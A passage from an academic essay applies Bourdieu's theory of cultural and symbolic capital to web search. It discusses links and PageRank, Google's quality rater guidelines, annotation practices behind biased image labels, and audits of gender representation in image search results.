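The comparison has limits. Web authors also link to pages to mock them, and the formula counts those links like any others. More importantly, a link shows a page's standing among people who run websites, not its author's class. Anne's advantage in the example came through a friend, so it began as social capital. To detect cultural capital, researchers would need to know authors' family backgrounds and test whether, among pages of equal quality, those by authors from educated families attract links from better-placed sites.

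### What links count for now

Links matter less in Google's ranking than they once did, though how much less is unclear. Google says in its guide to its ranking systems that PageRank has changed a lot since the company's launch but is still part of core ranking. It also lists systems that match queries to pages by meaning, detect spam, favor original reporting and limit how many results come from one site.

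Google's staff have played down the importance of links in ranking. According to Search Engine Land's *Links are not a top 3 Google Search ranking factor*, the Google analyst Gary Illyes said in 2023 that people overestimate links and that a page can rank without any. Search Engine Journal noticed that, in March 2024, Google removed the word "important" from a sentence about links in its documentation. But in a 2026 Zyppy survey of people who try to raise pages in the rankings for a living, 54.8 percent put links from other sites among the three most important factors. Both groups have a stake in the question, since Google has a reason to discourage people from buying links and some consultants sell help with acquiring them.

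Notes of an interview with a Google engineer, which the US Department of Justice published in its antitrust case against Google, describe PageRank as a single signal of "distance from a known good source" that feeds into a quality score. If that is right, someone must first decide which sources are good, so a site's standing would come partly from Google's choice of starting points as well as from web authors in general. The engineer also described the quality score as largely static and dependent more on the site than on the query. A site's reputation would therefore help it across many searches, much as a diploma keeps its value even if its holder has forgotten what they learned. However, Google says that good signals for a site do not guarantee a high position for all its pages.

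PPC Land reports that the court's later ruling on remedies cited James Allan, a computer scientist testifying for Google, who said that most of the quality signal comes from the page itself. Search Engine Roundtable cautions that such statements may not describe Google Search today. This evidence suggests that recognition through links still affects ranking, but it does not justify treating today's results as a ranking by PageRank.

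### What Google's quality raters reward

Google's engineers test changes to the ranking using scores from quality raters, who work for outside companies. Rijo (2026) puts their number at about 16,000 in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. They score how well a result answers a query and, separately, how good the page is. No single score changes a page's ranking, but court records show that Google trains some of its systems on the pooled scores. Google's John Mueller said in May 2026 that the raters' manual is not a guide to ranking (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). The manual is better evidence of what Google means by quality than of why any particular page ranks first.

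The current manual, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), asks raters to consider experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, or E-E-A-T. Experience means that the author has lived through what the page describes. Expertise means knowledge or skill. Authoritativeness means that people regard the author or site as a good source on the topic. Trust means that the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable. Google considers trust the most important of the four, so a dishonest page should get a low rating even if its author is skilled and well known.

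Authoritativeness comes close to Bourdieu's symbolic capital because it consists of recognition by others. Raters look for evidence of it in news articles, Wikipedia entries, experts' recommendations and, for newspapers, prestigious awards. For people who publish professionally, Google accepts degrees, citations, distinguished co-authors and employment history as signs of a good reputation. Degrees are institutionalized cultural capital. A rater who cannot judge a page on liver cancer can at least check whether its author qualified in medicine.

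Embodied cultural capital is harder to locate. Raters assess the effort, originality and skill that went into a page, which seems to allow for many kinds of skill. They may be able to tell from a video, for example, that someone is an expert hairdresser. But Google also tells raters to "represent the cultural standards of your rating locale," and a country rarely has one set of standards. A rater who finds a page clear and professional may be responding partly to the kind of prose that Anne learned at home. Google's instructions against rating by personal opinion would not prevent this, because the rater would not experience this reaction as an opinion.

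Several other instructions don't fit a simple reading of the manual as a defense of elite culture. Raters must not assume that an encyclopedia page is better than a humor page. They should not mark down a small site for having no reputation, and they should ignore traffic figures. They should also check official and academic pages for harm, as they would any other page. According to Rijo, Google added experience to the list in December 2022, which gave some credit to people without formal credentials.

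That credit is smaller on topics that could affect someone's health, money or safety, or society as a whole. For liver cancer, Google values the experience shared in a forum where patients describe how they are coping, but reserves treatment options and life expectancy for experts. For taxes, an amateur may make a funny video about the frustration of filling in the forms, but instructions should come from someone qualified. Personal accounts of such topics can still earn a high rating if they agree with established expert opinion, so experts still set the standard for accuracy.

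This can go wrong when experts lag behind the evidence. In spring 2020, people with Covid-19 wrote online that their symptoms had lasted for months, while health authorities were saying that mild cases usually cleared up in about two weeks. The patients were right, and they gave long Covid its name. A rater who strictly applied the current rule then would have had grounds to mark their pages down.

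The pooled scores may also hide what happens to small groups. Google combines ratings into a measure of "information satisfaction" from 0 to 100. Pandu Nayak, then a Google vice president, estimated in court that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by about half a point. If so, engineers might not notice a change that removed every useful page for a minority of users unless they calculated that group's score separately.

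### Telling expertise from prestige

Search engines have good reason to reward authority. Someone just diagnosed with liver cancer cannot test the advice on a page, and a wrong choice may be fatal. A medical degree is slow to earn and hard to fake, and a doctor who gives dangerous advice can lose a license. Google's own example of authority is a health site produced by a medical institution with content from doctors. A search engine that ignored such signs would have to rely more on popularity, clicks or fluent writing, which sellers of false cures can also produce. Ranking doctors and swindlers equally would do the most harm to people who have no doctor in the family to warn them.

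Bourdieu argued that scientists compete for prestige like everyone else, but that their rivals are also the people best able to expose their mistakes, so the competition can produce real knowledge. On this view, a credential may be both a sign of competence and a social privilege. How much it reflects each is a question for evidence, and the answer may differ between medicine, where people can see when a treatment fails, and literary criticism, where agreement among critics may be the only available check.

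In *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (2017), Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin measured the effect of prestige on peer review at a conference on web search and data mining. They gave the same papers to some reviewers who could see the authors' names and to others who could not. Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from leading universities and companies. Since both groups read the same papers, the names must have caused the difference. The reviewers were not necessarily wrong to use them, because a famous author's results might be more reliable than a reviewer could tell from the paper alone.

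An experiment on search quality should vary both the author's standing and the accuracy of the text. Researchers could take questions with known answers, such as the legal deadline for returning a deposit, and write a correct and an incorrect page for each. They would show raters each page under the name of a professor at a famous university, a qualified adviser at a local charity, or a person with no stated qualification, and ask them to score it using Google's manual. If raters usually gave the incorrect page a lower score whoever had signed it, they would be responding to accuracy. If they scored the correct page higher under the professor's name than under the adviser's, the difference would reflect prestige, since both are qualified and the text is the same.

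Researchers would also need to know how well authority predicts accuracy outside the experiment. They could have specialists grade a large sample of real pages with the authors' names removed, then compare the grades with the authors' credentials and the pages' positions in the results. If degrees predict accuracy but the university's fame does not improve the prediction, that is a reason for search engines to reward degrees but not fame. If pages by well-known institutions still rank higher than equally accurate and relevant pages by other qualified authors, the advantage looks like symbolic capital. Researchers would need a separate sample of claims that experts once rejected and later accepted, as with long Covid, because a test against current expert opinion cannot detect errors in that opinion.

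### Who knows how search works

Cultural capital may also affect what people find with a search engine. Anne might type "statutory deadline return tenancy deposit" and reach the relevant law, while Marc might type "landlord won't give my money back" and reach an advertisement for a claims company. The difference would come from Anne's better command of official language, which she picked up at home and which schools reward. But search engines that match pages by meaning have been narrowing this gap, so the two queries might now lead to the same page.

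Cotter and Reisdorf (2020), in *Algorithmic Knowledge Gaps*, studied what people know about how search engines choose results. They used a January 2017 survey of 2,018 internet users, weighted to represent the US online population. Respondents rated how much six factors influence the results they see, including their location and search history, the popularity of sites, and payments by advertisers. Higher ratings counted as greater knowledge. Each standardized coefficient in the table is the number of standard deviations by which knowledge changes when the other variable rises by one standard deviation.

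| Predictor of knowledge | Without search habits | With search habits |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Income | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Age | −0.12 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Self-rated search ability | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Frequency of searching | – | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Range of purposes | – | 0.46 |
| Variation explained | 9.2% | 27.4% |

Education made a small difference. Someone one standard deviation above average in education would score at about the 54th percentile in knowledge, instead of the 50th. Income, gender and race made no detectable difference once the other variables were in the model. Even the 9.2 percent overstates the role of social background, because the model also includes respondents' ratings of their own search ability, which predicted knowledge twice as strongly as education did.

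People who used search engines for many purposes, such as news, entertainment and finding a particular site, scored much higher on knowledge of algorithms. Cotter and Reisdorf were cautiously optimistic about this result because it suggests that people can learn about algorithms by using search engines. They acknowledged that people who search for many purposes may also read more about algorithms. Education and income were each only weakly related to the range of purposes (0.05). Multiplying 0.05 by 0.46, the association between varied use and knowledge, gives about 0.02, so varied use accounted for little of education's association with knowledge.

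The knowledge scale is doubtful. A person who answered "strong influence" to every item would receive the highest possible score without knowing anything. Some of those answers are also debatable. Because paid places are separate from the ordinary results, a respondent who thought payment had no influence on those results might have understood the system better than one who thought it had a strong influence. People who tend to choose high numbers on questionnaires would also report using search for many purposes, which could account for part of the 0.46. Google helped fund the research, although Cotter and Reisdorf state that the company neither saw nor approved the article before publication.

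On the other hand, the survey may understate the effect of education. It left out people who were not online. Its highest educational category was a college degree, and the average respondent had at least some college, which left little room for differences to appear.

Later surveys also found gaps by education, though they used other measures. In *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware* (2021), Anne-Britt Gran, Peter Booth and Taina Bucher reported that about three in five Norwegians said they had little or no awareness of algorithms. In *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context* (2021), Brahim Zarouali, Natali Helberger and Claes de Vreese surveyed about 2,100 Dutch adults on specific false beliefs about algorithms, and found such beliefs more common among older people, women and people with less education. Testing false beliefs is an improvement because respondents can't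 score well by agreeing with everything. In *Artificial intelligence and the dawn of an algorithmic divide*, Eder and Sjøvaag describe similar gaps in awareness of AI, but they study news rather than search, and they consider research on this inequality limited.

People can search well without knowing how the algorithms work. Alexander van Deursen and Jan van Dijk tested skill directly in *Internet Skills and the Digital Divide* (2011) by giving about a hundred Dutch adults assignments to complete online. Most participants could use the buttons and menus, but many had trouble finding information and using it for a purpose. Education was related to every type of skill, while age was a disadvantage mainly for the technical ones. These tests are better evidence than a questionnaire, but they predate search engines that match queries by meaning or write answers.

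### The dispute over cultural capital

Sociologists of education have argued for decades about whether cultural capital explains much, and their objections apply to search as well. In *The Unfulfilled Promise of Cultural Capital Theory* (2001), Paul Kingston complained that researchers had used the term for too many different things, from visits to the opera to good study habits. He argued that cultural capital in Bourdieu's sense, a class-based culture that institutions reward because it belongs to the privileged, explains little of the link between privilege and success at school.

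Alice Sullivan tested several components of cultural capital separately in *Cultural Capital and Educational Attainment* (2001), a survey of pupils aged about 16 in four English schools. Watching more demanding television programs and reading were both related to exam results, partly because pupils who did these things had larger vocabularies and knew more about culture. Visits to museums, theaters and concerts made no significant difference once she took other factors into account. This suggests that schools were rewarding useful knowledge more than familiarity with high culture. Parents passed on cultural capital, but there was still a large class difference in results among pupils with similar amounts of it.

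A link between museum visits and good marks could also come from parents' education or children's ability. Educated parents, for example, may both take their children to museums and help them with algebra. In *Does Cultural Capital Really Affect Academic Achievement?* (2011), Mads Meier Jæger addressed this problem by comparing American siblings and following the same children over time. Siblings share their parents' schooling and much else, so these shared advantages can't explain differences between them. Cultural capital still had some positive effects on reading and mathematics scores, but they were smaller than earlier researchers had reported.

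John Goldthorpe raised a more fundamental objection in *"Cultural Capital"* (2007). He distinguished the "domesticated" work of Bourdieu's followers, which shows only that cultural resources at home help children at school, from Bourdieu's own "wild" claim that schools cannot make up for what families fail to provide. He argued that sociologists already knew the domesticated version under other names, and that the history of education refutes the wild one because schools gave large numbers of children from uneducated homes qualifications that their parents never had.

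Annette Lareau and Elliot Weininger defended the concept in *Cultural Capital in Educational Research* (2003), arguing that Bourdieu never limited it to high culture or separated it from ability. They proposed studying how people use their knowledge and skills when they face an institution's standards, for example when a parent persuades a school to move a child to a better class. If ability is partly the product of earlier cultural investment, as Bourdieu thought, controlling for ability at 16 removes some of the effect that his theory predicts. Sibling comparisons also miss any advantage that all the children in a family share.

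These replies are reasonable, but if cultural capital includes every skill that brings success, the claim that it brings success is true by definition. Lareau and Weininger's version avoids this problem only if researchers identify the standard in advance and show that some families prepare their children for it better than others.

Jæger and Stine Møllegaard found more specific support for Bourdieu in *Cultural Capital, Teacher Bias, and Educational Success* (2017), a study of identical twins in Denmark. Twins with more cultural capital than their co-twins were more likely to complete the academic track of secondary school. Cultural capital also led teachers to overestimate pupils' ability in examinations, where they saw the pupils briefly, but not in marks for the whole year. This result is relevant to search because Google tells raters to spend a few minutes examining a page's main content.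 If brief contact makes examiners rely on cultural signals, raters who have half an hour should be less impressed by a famous university than raters who have three minutes. The experiment with the professor and the local adviser could test this by varying the time allowed.

### Measuring cultural capital in search

The dispute suggests that researchers should not combine all of a skilled user's abilities into one score. Knowledge of ranking, command of official vocabulary and the ability to judge a source may have different causes. Researchers need questions with right and wrong answers to test knowledge, and a task to test skill. Familiarity with prestigious names is closer to what Bourdieu meant by cultural capital, but it might mislead a user when prestigious sources are not the most accurate.

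Respondents' own education cannot show whether families pass on search skill. Cotter and Reisdorf did not report parents' education, so their coefficient of 0.11 could reflect what respondents learned at college or at work. To test Bourdieu's claim, researchers should record parents' education and measure verbal ability separately, then report the results with and without controlling for ability. The results without the control would include any effect that upbringing has through verbal ability, and the results with it would show what cultural capital adds among people of similar ability. If parents' education made no difference in either case, search skill might still be unequal, but families would not be passing it on.

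Studies also need to be large. A survey of about 650 people has a good chance of detecting a standardized effect of 0.11. Suppose parental education has an effect of that size on search skill, and search skill has an effect of 0.2 on the quality of the information people find. The combined effect is 0.022, and a survey would need about 16,000 people to have the same chance of detecting it directly. Small effects might accumulate over thousands of searches, but researchers would have to follow people over time to show that they do.

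An experiment with the deposit question would be cheaper. Researchers could show the problem in pictures, to avoid suggesting words, and ask people from different backgrounds to type what they would search for. They would then run every query from the same location in a clean browser and have housing lawyers grade the top results without seeing the queries. If the queries of people with less educated parents returned worse pages, the search engine would be rewarding a certain way of using language, much as the teacher did with Anne and Marc. If the pages were equally good but these people chose worse ones, the inequality would lie in how people judge results, and better matching of queries to pages would not reduce it.

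## Tracing outputs to the people and data behind them

Google's labels described women and men differently, but the labels alone do not show who or what caused this. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya wrote that, ideally, researchers would study the designers, engineers and owners who shaped the algorithm. Google's secrecy made this infeasible, so they used Bourdieu's theory instead. If the algorithm repeats its makers' values, as a child repeats the values it was raised with, researchers can learn about the people behind the algorithm by querying it.

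The training data had designers too, who chose labels that contained a hierarchy and ignored the problem. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya therefore used the theory to assign "clear-cut responsibility" to the algorithm's designers and owners for any effects on society that researchers detected. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, they still linked the results to the "attitudes" of designers and owners.

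### What the child analogy can support

A listener might guess from the way Marc talks that he did not grow up in a lawyer's family, but could not tell which teacher or relative taught him a particular word. Even the guess about his family depends on having heard many people whose backgrounds the listener knew. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya had only one algorithm, and nobody outside Google had observed how it was developed. To infer something about makers from outputs, researchers would need to compare several systems built by different companies. If rival search engines that drew on the same web pages also called adult women "girl," Google's company culture would be an unlikely explanation.

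Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya themselves weakened the inference by arguing that the labels mirrored attitudes common in Western societies. The more common an attitude is, the less we can learn about any particular team from finding it in a label.

### Five possible sources of one label

Suppose Google labels a picture of a fifty-year-old woman "girl." At least five explanations are possible, and each would leave different evidence.

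| Possible source | How it would produce "girl" | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Web captions | Web authors call adult women "girls," and the system learns the word from them | "Girl" is common in captions of similar pictures, and the label changes when engineers retrain the system on rewritten captions |
| Past queries | Users type "girl" and click on pictures of adult women | Search logs contain the phrase before the label appears, and the label follows changes in what users type while captions stay the same |
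| Annotators' categories | The instructions offer no category for adult women, or annotators choose the wrong one | The written instructions or the annotators' original labels contain the error |
| Ranking objective | The system also considers "woman" but gives "girl" a higher score, perhaps because it attracts more clicks | The label changes when engineers alter the objective and keep the data the same |
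| Neglect | Staff know about the label, or could easily find out, and leave it in place | Dated complaints and test results show what staff knew, and the company fixed similar problems quickly |

Neglect can accompany any of the other four, because it explains why a label survived, not where it came from. The others can also combine. For example, captions might supply both "girl" and "woman" while the ranking objective favors the more popular word.

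The company holds most of this evidence, but outsiders can get some of it. Google's labels included "indian sweet girl" and "black men hair twist," which look more like search queries than captions. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya acknowledged that the algorithm might have learned from users' associations. A researcher could check whether autocomplete suggests the same phrases and whether web pages use them beside similar pictures.

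Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tested the caption explanation on models whose training data is public. LAION-400M contains 400 million web pictures paired with text from the same pages. The researchers used software to find nearly 200 million people in the pictures and record their apparent gender. For each of over 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner," they selected pictures that had the word in the caption and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured how strongly CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, associated each word with women or men after training on LAION-400M. The share showing women predicted 57 to 71 percent of the variation in CLIP's associations across words, depending on which pictures the researchers used for the test. The figure was about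 64 percent for Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data.

This is good evidence that captions matter, but it doesn't mean they caused about two-thirds of the bias. The percentage measures how well differences between words in the data predict differences in the model, and a model that exaggerated every difference could score just as high. Suppose women appeared in 60 percent of the pictures captioned "dancer," 50 percent of those captioned "client" and 40 percent of those captioned "sailor." If an image generator showed women 80, 50 and 20 percent of the time, the captions would predict its results perfectly even though the generator had tripled the gap. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that models may amplify bias. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of non-white people.

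Even if captions alone explained the bias, the millions of people who wrote them did not decide how a search engine would use them. The decision that could be traced to particular people would be the engineers' choice to train on the captions without correcting them.

### Responsibility without intention

Finding that decision would not be enough to assign blame. Bourdieu's theory makes blame harder to assign because it explains inequality without assuming bad intentions. An engineer who sees nothing odd about "girl" may be as sincere as Marc's teacher. If engineers' dispositions come from their upbringing, a critic could trace responsibility back to their schools and families without ever identifying anyone to blame.

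The best reply relies on a moral principle that isn't part of the theory. People are responsible for harm they can foresee and could reasonably prevent, whether or not they intend it. In a related argument, the philosopher Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) distinguishes blame for past wrongs from a shared responsibility to change unjust structures, and holds that what we can ask of people depends partly on their power to change those structures. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya come close to this position when they argue that designers should prevent harm even if the algorithm learned its associations from users.

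A company can have this power without knowing where a label came from. In 2015, Google Photos labeled a picture of two Black people "gorillas." The Verge reported in 2018 that Google had dealt with the problem by removing "gorilla" from the labels its software could apply. This crude fix stopped the label without repairing whatever had produced it. The incident also gave Google good reason to expect that its other image products might apply offensive labels.

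On this principle, some people are more responsible than others. A blogger who captioned a photograph years ago could not have foreseen how a search engine would use the caption. An annotator who sees the problem may have no power to change the categories, while a product manager who has read the complaints may be able to change the system. The principle also does not make designers responsible for every social effect that researchers detect, since some effects may be unforeseeable or have other causes. But Bourdieu's theory gives designers a reason to expect that a system trained on ordinary usage will repeat the hierarchies in it, so designers who know this cannot claim to be surprised when it does.

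### The executives test

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya also wanted to confront powerful people with the algorithm. They described this as studying up, which means researching powerful people and institutions. The anthropologist Laura Nader had called for it in 1972 because her colleagues mostly studied people with little power.

The researchers chose nine men and nine women who were current or former executives, founders or presidents of technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Sheryl Sandberg and Ginni Rometty. Google normally recognized such people and returned their names. To avoid this, they took ten stills of each person from YouTube videos, which gave them 180 pictures that Google had not indexed.

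| Result | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct labels | 13 | 45 |
| Most common labels | "blond" or "girl," 81% | "gentleman," 30% |
| Google recognized the person or their profession | 6% | 22% |

The men's other labels included "business person," "public speaking" and "talented." Some labels were wrong. Google returned "singing" for people holding microphones, and it identified Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as a police officer.

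The difference between "girl" and "gentleman" is probably not due to chance in the small sample. Stills of one person are not independent, so it is safer to compare nine women with nine men. If each still received one label, about 73 of the women's 90 labels were "blond" or "girl", so at least six of the nine women must have received one of these words on more than half of their stills. No label except "gentleman" appeared more than five times among the men, so at most one man could have received "blond" or "girl" that often. A split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and the real split was probably wider. The test also doesn't rely on the main study's doubtful age and gender tags, because the executives' ages and genders are public.

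The numbers of distinct labels are harder to interpret because names add to the count, as in the main test. Google recognized the man or his profession in about 20 stills. The web has far more pictures of Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos than of most finance chiefs, so some of the difference between 45 and 13 may reflect fame. "Blond" may also be accurate, since several of the women have fair hair. To find out whether Google mentioned hair more readily for women, the researchers would have needed fair-haired men for comparison.

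The test also lacks a comparison group of ordinary people. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya wanted to show how the algorithm treated executives once it had stripped them of their privilege, but they did not submit stills of unknown women and men on the same stages, in similar clothes and lighting. Without these, nobody can tell whether Google treated the executives better than, worse than or the same as other people. The researchers also claimed to have shown an extreme lack of diversity at the top of the industry, but they cannot establish this from a list of 18 people they chose themselves.

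The test also provides no evidence of origin, because the origin claim is about what the 18 people did and the stills show only what they look like. Twelve of them are listed as leaders of companies other than Google, its parent Alphabet or Google's subsidiary YouTube. The researchers did not examine what the other six had decided about image search.

Barabas, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Studying up*, applied Nader's idea to algorithms in a way that comes closer to examining decisions. Many US courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, but these researchers instead studied the people with authority over defendants. *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* describes a tool that predicts judges' behavior from court records and from personal details found on the web, such as age and marital status. It estimates whether a bail decision will keep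 someone in jail for over 48 hours, which its makers call a "failure to adhere" to the Constitution. That definition is open to dispute, but the tool at least uses records of what judges decided. Such research can also be difficult to carry out. The state paused the original study because it considered questions about judges' behavior too politically risky, and the researchers later reused the data.

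### Annotators and their clients

Researchers have had more success getting access to the companies that label pictures for other firms. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two of them in 2019 and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers who use labeled data. One company, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mostly from very poor neighborhoods, and paid annotators $1.70 an hour. The other, in Sofia, relied on refugees and migrants from the Middle East and paid them by the picture or the label.

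One of the Sofia company's clients wanted labels for a face recognition program for mobile phones. Its emailed instructions defined people aged 2 to 16 as boys or girls and those aged 16 to 65 as men or women. They also listed seven ethnic groups, including "Caucasian," "Korean" and "Afroamerican," but did not mention the Middle East, where the annotators came from. Ali, the annotator who managed the project, found it easy and said that nobody had asked him anything about it. The company's founder said that when in doubt, they usually obeyed the client.

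If Google's labels had come from instructions like these, an annotator who labeled a fifty-year-old woman "girl" would have made a mistake. But if the instructions had offered only "boy" and "girl," the source of the label would be the person who wrote them. Researchers therefore need to see the instructions as well as the labels to tell who introduced the bias.

A client in Buenos Aires let annotators choose their own categories for the vehicles in a gas station video. The annotators wondered whether an SUV counted as a car and tried to guess what the client would value. Miceli and colleagues interpret such cases as symbolic power, because annotators took for granted both the categories and the client's right to set them. This counts against the common assumption that biased labels come mainly from annotators' personal prejudices.

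The study provides better evidence that annotators followed instructions than that they believed in the categories. People can obey a paying client without finding the client's view of the world natural. Many of the Sofia annotators spoke limited English and, as the researchers acknowledge, gave simplified answers, so those who said "it's easy" may have had doubts they didn't express. The researchers chose companies with clear hierarchies, where imposed categories may be easier to find than on a website that distributes small tasks to anonymous workers.

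In the fieldwork, annotators, reviewers, team leaders, quality analysts and clients could all affect a label, and nobody recorded who had decided what. Miceli and colleagues concluded that this diluted accountability, though they did not accuse anyone of bad intentions.

Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, argue more generally that researchers should talk about power instead of bias. In 2015, Facebook's software rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans as not real. A researcher looking for bias might add more Indigenous names to the training data. Miceli, Posada and Yang would also ask who decides what a real name is, and whether Facebook needs the rule at all. They also claim that data is always biased, which is less helpful because researchers still have to distinguish better datasets from worse ones. Labeling a woman of fifty "girl"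 is a mistake by almost any standard, and more careful labeling would correct it, but it can't settle whether a dataset should classify people as "Caucasian" at all.

Like annotators, search companies' quality raters apply a manual that somebody else wrote. Colten Meisner, Brooke Erin Duffy and Malte Ziewitz studied them in *The Labor of Search Engine Evaluation: Making Algorithms More Human or Humans More Algorithmic?* (2022). Researchers could test whether the manual changes raters' judgments by asking new raters to score the same pages before and after reading it. If their scores for pages by famous institutions rose only afterward, the preference would come from the people who wrote the manual.

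### Engineers and the meaning of relevance

In *Search Engine Bias*, Van Couvering (2009) analyzed interviews from around 2005 in which eleven people who had built search engines, mostly senior engineers, explained how they decided what counts as a good result. They described quality as either customer satisfaction or relevance. By "customers" they meant users, although advertisers were the ones paying. Many of the interviewees disliked advertisers' influence on the product.

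Treating relevance as a technical matter helped the engineers protect their work from other departments. One explained that the business side wanted more relevance as long as it seemed "purely technical," but that sales and marketing staff would start asking for features once the company considered letting users define relevance for themselves. The engineers knew that relevance depends on what each user has in mind, so they collected people's judgments of which results were good and treated those judgments as an objective target. One was still puzzled that users had rated his company's results below a competitor's after an internal experiment had found his company's "actually better."

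Van Couvering drew on the sociologist Anthony Giddens rather than Bourdieu, but her interviews fit Bourdieu's idea of a field. Engineers and sales staff competed over what counted as quality, and the engineers' expertise was worth more when everyone accepted relevance as a technical measurement. The interviews also suggest that people who build search engines can mistake a social judgment for a neutral fact, as users may. The engineers mentioned excluding some sites, automatically including others and adjusting results under pressure from executives. They saw no problem with these practices because they considered them all ways to improve relevance. Only two interviewees hinted at a standard of public service, such as fairness or equal access.

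These interviews, now about twenty years old, show how engineers justified their decisions but don't connect any decision to a particular result. Outsiders still have little independent evidence for checking the companies' idea of quality. According to *The enshittification of online search?* (2025), past research consists mainly of the industry's own studies, most of them by Google and Bing, and academic studies that are old or small.

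### Mapping the field around a search product

Annotators, raters and engineers each see only part of the process. A field analysis examines them alongside owners, advertisers and regulators to find out who could have changed an output and what they stood to gain or lose. A researcher could start with the distinction between economic, state and social power in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (Balch, 2024). Balch argues that economic power dominates because a few companies own the best hardware, hire the best researchers and support the most widely used software. This may be true, but it would explain "girl" and "gentleman" equally well, so the researcher needs a more detailed account of the field.

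1. Start with one output. Save the label or ranking with its date, and list everything that might have produced it, including captions, queries, categories and objectives.

2. Trace the data. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) recommends a "data biography," which records who collected and owns a dataset, and where, when, why and how they collected it. For labels, also find out who chose the categories, who settled disagreements and whose product the labels were for.

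3. List the people and organizations involved, with the resources and aims of each. Engineers have technical authority, advertisers have money, and regulators have legal powers. Relations may be mixed. Van Couvering found that marketers and search companies collaborated in some ways, competed in others and were sometimes indifferent to each other.

4. Look for disputes and find out who won. Court records, rater manuals and interviews with former staff are useful here. Records from the time of a decision are usually more reliable than later memories, and a patent proves only that a company considered a method.

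5. Test the connection with the output. A motive does not prove that someone's decision had an effect, so compare results before and after a dated change. Check whether search engines with other owners produce the same result.

6. Assign responsibility last. Record whether each person or team could have foreseen the effect, whether they could have changed it and what that would have cost. Where the evidence is missing, leave the entry blank.

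## Testing whether search results help inequality persist

Researchers can know who could have changed a page of search results without knowing how the page affects the people who see it. The recognition claim is that these people take the results as neutral, and the reproduction claim is that the results help inequality persist. Social scientists have tested parts of both claims by comparing search results with official statistics and by showing people altered pages. Most studied gender, some also studied race or age, and hardly any studied class.

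### Mirroring, exaggerating and inventing

Suppose women hold 30 percent of the seats in a parliament. If women are also 30 percent of the politicians in the search results, the results mirror the inequality. At 15 percent they exaggerate it, and at 40 percent they understate it. Results can also show an inequality that doesn't exist, for example by showing women in a job as younger than men when their average ages are the same. As in any disparity audit, the conclusion depends on the benchmark, which in the parliament example is women's actual share of the seats.

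People who see results that mirror a real gender gap in parliament learn something true, so any harm must come from what they conclude from it, such as that politics is not for women. Those results will also change when the parliament does, whereas results that show an invented difference could continue to show it however much society changed.

In *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026) report that the gender makeup of people in image search results for parliaments mostly matches that of the parliaments themselves. In August 2023 they searched Google Images for 84 parliamentary chambers in 56 countries, using an internet address in each country and its main language. They added "person" to each chamber's name, as in "senate person," to get pictures of people rather than buildings. They didn't use "politician" because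 many languages would have forced them to choose a male or female form. Amazon's face analysis software then classified the gender of 58,343 people in 6,363 pictures.

On average, women made up 29.2 percent of the people in a picture for lower or single chambers (95 percent confidence interval 26.8 to 31.7) and 28.1 percent for upper chambers. Women actually held 26.7 percent of parliamentary seats worldwide. The share of women in the results was below their real share in 20 chambers, above it in 21, and not significantly different in the other 43. The researchers had expected Google to add its own bias against women, but on average it did not. Some of the 43 chambers may still have real gaps. The results for the US Senate understated women's share by 5.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from almost 0 to 11.6, so the test could easily have missed a similar gap in another chamber.

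Rohrbach and colleagues repeated the audit in March 2024 with 20 chambers in 11 countries. Twenty automated browsers ran each query from 11 locations, collecting 152,098 pictures. Women's average share of the results was 22.5 percent for lower chambers and 27.0 percent for upper ones. Each additional percentage point of women in a chamber was associated with about half a point more women in its results. The confidence interval is narrow (0.46 to 0.53) because the researchers ran 4,400 queries, but they covered only 20 chambers. When they counted each chamber once, the correlation was 0.33 and no longer significant. The larger first audit found significant correlations of 0.38 for lower chambers and 0.57 for upper ones, so the relationship is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

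If the figure of one half is right, the share of women varies less in search results than in parliaments. Suppose the two shares are equal at 27 percent. A parliament with 10 percent women would then appear in the results to have 18.5 percent, and one with 45 percent would appear to have 36 percent. The results would understate inequality in the first country and exaggerate it in the second. Old photographs that stay online after an election might partly explain why results lag in countries where women have recently gained seats.

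The choice of benchmark affected how the researchers described their findings. In a 2024 preprint, *Finding the white male*, they reported that Google consistently underrepresented women in 56 countries, which is true relative to equal shares of women and men. In the published version, they put more weight on the comparison with actual parliaments and called the evidence of underrepresentation mixed.

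On average, image search results somewhat overstate men's share of an occupation. For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour," in August 2020. They hired 6,392 people to label the faces and scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). Across the 685 occupations they could match with US labor statistics, the average score was 0.08 in the workforce and 0.15 in the images, so women's average share was 46 percent in the workforce and 42.5 percent in the images. This modest gap of 3.5 percentage points is in line with earlier audits of fewer jobs.

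They also compared the pictures with text, using a program that measures how often the name of a category occurs near words such as "she" or "he" in Google News. Across 2,986 categories, the average score was 0.14 for images and 0.03 for text. One reason is that a writer can mention a doctor without indicating a gender, but a photograph of a doctor usually indicates one. The two scores measure different things, because one is a share of faces and the other is based on distances between words. It is therefore safer to conclude that images make gender more conspicuous than that they are over four times as biased.

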